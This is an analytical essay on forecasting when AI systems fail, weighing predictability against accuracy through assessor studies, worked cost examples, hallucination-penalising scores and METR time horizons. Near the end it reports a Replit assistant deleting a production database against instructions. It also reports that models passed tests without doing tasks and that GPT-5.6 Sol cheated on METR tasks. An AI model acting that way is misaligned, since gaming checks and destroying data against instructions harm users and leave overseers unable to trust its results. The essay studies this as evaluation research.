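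ADeLe's AUROC of 0.84 is not directly comparable with PredictaBoard's 0.7, because ADeLe mixes very easy benchmarks with very hard ones. GPT-4o got 98.9% right on one about dates and 27.2% on one about chemistry, so an assessor can score well by recognising the kind of question. PredictaBoard's assessors had to separate successes from failures within a single exam. Even word embeddings reach 0.805 on ADeLe, so the rubrics can't account for most of the gap between 0.84 and 0.7. Zhou and colleagues also removed the roughly 12% of questions on which two AI graders did not clearly agree whether GPT-4o's answer was right, although such cases are common in real work.

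The averages also hide weaker predictions for stronger models. For GPT-4o, AUROC falls only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, it falls from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions that challenge the best models. None of the 15 is a current model, and today's models would provide even fewer failures to learn from unless harder questions are added to the battery.

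It is unclear whether an assessor would now predict failures better than a model's own ratings do. Zhou and colleagues say that models' uncertainty estimates are no better than outside assessors, but they cite an earlier doctoral thesis for this, and their main results don't include the comparison. In a smaller test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Claude's and GPT's ratings of their own ability reached an AUROC of 0.89, but the models gave these ratings only after answering. An operator could also give the assessor the model's rating as an extra input.

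### Forecasts for agents

Agents are harder to forecast, because the task description may reveal little about what they will run into. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on individual coding tasks. Its forecasts improved when the predictor could use the existing code, tests and reference solution as well as the problem statement. This helps benchmark designers, but someone fixing a new bug has no reference solution. The method also treats each model and each scaffold (the software through which a model acts) as a known category, so it cannot yet handle an entirely new agent.

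*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses a much larger record, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 combinations of model and scaffold. It aims to predict a task's difficulty from its description and other information available before any agent runs. Each agent attempted each of its tasks only 1.2 times on average, so it is hard to tell whether a particular agent failed by bad luck or would fail every time.

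*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the demand rubrics to jobs, but its ability profiles describe models on their own. A deployed agent may have memory, planning software and tools that make up for a model's weaknesses. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe in work on propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Propensities matter for prediction because an agent that can do a task may still fail by taking a reckless shortcut.

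### Rare failures

Severe failures are often rare, so an assessor has few examples to learn from. If one case in 10,000 fails severely, a random sample as large as ADeLe would contain one or two examples. Testing the assessor also requires many cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted case in 1,000 goes wrong, an operator needs about 3,000 accepted test cases without a single failure. For one in a million, the number is about three million. Researchers can find more examples by deliberately provoking failures, which could teach an assessor to recognise them but would not show how often they occur in normal use.

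## When is a more predictable system better than one with a higher average score?

Zhou and colleagues claim that a more predictable system is preferable "all else being equal". This is hard to dispute, because a user can always ignore a forecast of failure. One exception is when the forecast also reaches an attacker, such as a spammer who would like to know which messages a filter will miss. Zhou and colleagues also make the stronger claim that predictability "should be prioritised over performance", which could mean choosing a system that makes more mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues take the same view of AI agents, preferring a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

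### The reasons for putting predictability first

Zhou and colleagues give five reasons why predictability matters. The first is trust, because people who cannot tell good answers from bad ones will rely on a system too much or too little. The second is liability, which usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, so an unforeseeable failure may leave nobody responsible. The third is control, because a human supervisor who doesn't know when to step in provides only a false sense of security. The fourth is alignment with a user's interests or values, which requires anticipating whether a request will turn out well for that user. The last is safety, because an operator has to know the safe operating conditions to keep a system within them.

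These are good reasons to want some predictability, but they don't establish that it should come first. A safe car needs both brakes and steering, but an engineer can't tell from that how much of one to give up for the other. Rabanser and colleagues' appeal to aviation doesn't settle the priority either, because aviation regulators want failures to be both predictable and very rare. The US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

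Zhou and colleagues concede that the two goals conflict, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. They suggest plotting systems by accuracy and predictability to find the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Their example is the Animal AI Olympics, a competition in which programs navigate a simulated arena to reach rewards. The entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much less predictable, and they write that such a plot could show Juohmaru to be preferable.

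The plot alone cannot show which agent to choose when each beats the other on one measure. That choice depends on how much accuracy a gain in predictability is worth, and Zhou and colleagues don't give either agent's accuracy. A weak agent can also look predictable just because it usually fails. By the *p*(1 − *p*) formula, a forecaster who knows only an agent's average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the agent succeeds 10% of the time and 0.25 if it succeeds half the time.

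Across the competition, most of the forecasters' success came from such averages. Predicting every outcome from the average of all agents gave a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own average lowered it to 0.176. Adding the three most useful features of each task, such as the reward's size and distance, lowered it only to 0.154.

### How much does an error cost?

An invented example shows how the choice depends on how harmful errors are. Two systems each face 1,000 cases. System A is right on 95% of them, and its errors have no pattern. System B is right on 85%, but an assessor picks out 800 cases on which B is right 99% of the time, and the operator rejects the other 200. A correct answer is worth 1, a rejected case 0, and an error −*c*.

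Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and a declined case scores zero. System A gets 950 right and 50 wrong, so it scores 950 − 50*c*. System B gets 792 right and 8 wrong on the cases it accepts, so it scores 792 − 8*c*. B is better once *c* exceeds 158/42, or about 3.8.

Both systems could be used with a checker that catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm. Each check subtracts 0.2 from the total, and a caught error is worth 0. With checking, A yields 750 − 5*c*. B yields 632 − 0.8*c* if only its accepted answers are checked.

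| Cost of an error | A | B | A with checker | B with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **900** | 784 | 745 | 631 |
| 5 | 700 | **752** | 725 | 628 |
| 20 | −50 | 632 | **650** | 616 |
| 50 | −1,550 | 392 | 500 | **592** |

The checked version of A does better than unchecked B once *c* passes 14, and checked B does best above about 28. The more predictable system is therefore better, then worse, then better again as the penalty for errors rises.

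If a person can handle each rejected case for a net value of *r*, unchecked B gains 200*r*, and its first threshold drops to (158 − 200*r*)/42. With *r* = 0.5, B is better than A once *c* exceeds 1.4. With *r* above 0.79, B is better even if errors do no harm. If rejection is harmful, for example because a patient has to wait, *r* is negative, and at *r* = −0.5 the threshold rises to 6.1.

B's assessor in this example would have an AUROC of about 0.94, which is optimistic. The best pair in PredictaBoard reached about 0.7, and the ADeLe assessor averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks.

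An operator can also add an assessor without switching to a less accurate system. When Hernández-Orallo's group used one to reject GPT-3's likely failures at data wrangling, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. For every 1,000 cases, the assessor rejected about 206 wrong answers and about 8 right ones. Using it is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 0.04 of a right one. This is a strong case for building assessors, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept a less capable system.

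### Scores that reward guessing

Most public benchmarks in effect set *c* to zero. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including this one, give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses will therefore never score worse on average than one that declines, however small its chance of being right. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the grading encourages them to build models that guess instead of declining.

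Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure should decline, since answering would earn it −0.6 on average, while one that is 80% sure can expect 0.2.

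The penalty plays the same role as *c* in the example above. If a rejected case is worth nothing, an operator should accept a case only when the chance of success is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 75% when *c* is 3 and 98% when *c* is 50. System A has a 95% chance on every case, so it is worth using without a checker until *c* reaches 19.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly all of them and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes many fewer errors.

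Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, which lowered accuracy. When the researchers stated the penalty for wrong answers in the question and graded accordingly, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored.

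A score that penalizes errors is still an average, so benchmarks can reward a system for recognizing when it is likely to fail and still rank systems by a single number. However, such a score gives no credit for failures that only an outside assessor could predict.

Composite indices, which combine several benchmarks into one number, can also hide large differences in how models fail. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 scored 60 on one such index, the Intelligence Index, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57. A separate measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to get a question right. It was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude. A user for whom wrong answers are especially harmful might well prefer Claude despite its lower index score.

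### Does higher accuracy solve the problem?

The simplest reason to put capability first is that a more accurate system leaves fewer failures to predict. If system A's accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, B would be better only if one error outweighed more than 99 correct answers. At 99.2%, A would make 8 errors in 1,000 cases, the same number B makes on the cases it accepts, and A would be the better choice however harmful an error was.

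Rabanser and colleagues reply that capability makes reliability redundant only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. But in the example, an imperfect A still wins if it makes no more errors than B makes after rejection. Rabanser and colleagues also compare models of equal accuracy, but like the six-car example, that comparison supports only the weaker claim.

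Their measurements are better evidence that accuracy alone is not enough. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents attempted each task five times and rated their own confidence afterwards. Overall reliability improved only slightly, despite large gains in accuracy. Calibration improved noticeably, but AUROC improved only on the customer-service tasks. On GAIA, AUROC stayed about the same, and some of the newest models did worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

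The 26 customer-service tasks are too few for precise comparisons. The main predictability score is based on the Brier score, which can improve through accuracy alone, so the lack of progress in AUROC on GAIA is more informative.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in a way that distinguishes occasional from dependable success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the "time horizon". The researchers timed people on software tasks and fitted a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. In terms of the worked example, the 50% horizon is the longest task worth attempting when an error does as much harm as a success does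 good, and the 80% horizon is the longest when an error does four times as much harm.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The task length at each success rate was doubling about every seven months, so models could be expected to reach 80% success after 14 months on tasks where they had started at 50%. This supports putting capability first, since models become dependable at a task fairly soon after they begin to succeed at it occasionally.

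The two horizons can still rank models differently. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 6.4 hours on the 50% horizon. On the 80% horizon, Gemini leads with 90 minutes to Claude's 70. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this reversal may not be real, but it shows how the better choice could depend on the consequences of failure.

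The gap between the horizons also indicates how well task length predicts failure. If a model solved everything up to a certain length and nothing longer, the horizons would be equal, and a user would need only a time estimate to know what to delegate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon. For the six 2025 and 2026 models that Metavert lists, it is four to ten times as long. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' results instead of timing people, finds a smaller gap for frontier models, with a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. None of these figures suggests that length has become a better predictor of failure as models have improved.

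The same ratio can mean different things at different task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

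Other features might predict failure better than task length does. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A good assessor could in principle separate the tasks the agent always solves from those it never solves.

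METR also defends not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%. This is a reasonable defence of using the 50% horizon to track progress. But an operator for whom an error does 99 times as much harm as a success does good needs the 99% horizon, and METR expects the similar trend without having measured it.

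### When failed attempts are cheap

Accuracy matters more than predictability when a cheap checker can catch every error. In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean verified, and a failed proof wastes little more than computing time. Suppose the checker in the worked example cost 0.01 per answer and never missed an error. A would yield 940, and B would do best by attempting all 1,000 cases, which would yield 840. A would yield more than B however high *c* was. Capability is even more valuable when a system can make repeated attempts. A system that proves a theorem on one attempt in 50 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

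Few checkers are this good. A formal proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the intended statement. Software tests are easier to fool. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, because the model had passed the test without properly doing the task.

Work that depends on judgement is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes models designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. Checking such work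 takes an expert's time, so an operator has more reason to want to know in advance which attempts are worth checking.

Checking afterwards also doesn't help if the action is irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They propose stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that works unattended.

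### Rejected cases and dangerous capabilities

Even with good forecasts, a system will reject some cases it would have answered correctly, as System B did with 58 of its 200 rejected cases. The rejections may also fall mainly on one group. With the face classifier described earlier, rejecting the cases most likely to fail would deny the service mostly to women with darker skin. A human fallback can prevent much of this harm if it is as fast and as good as the service everyone else gets. Otherwise, improving the system's accuracy for that group is better than predicting its failures.

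Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also have good reason to put capability first, because they need to know the most a model can do. If a model can help with a cyberattack in one attempt out of twenty, an attacker can keep trying, so being able to predict the nineteen failures matters little. Before its main tests, METR tries each model on a small set of tasks, chooses suitable software for running it, and fixes problems that could hide its abilities.

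This is a good argument about what evaluators should measure, but it doesn't show which system a user should choose. Evaluators also make predictions, since concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability means forecasting how it will do on untested tasks. Zhou and colleagues' programme also includes predicting whether a model will produce harmful output.

The ceiling is also hard to measure if a model behaves in ways its evaluators did not plan for. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.
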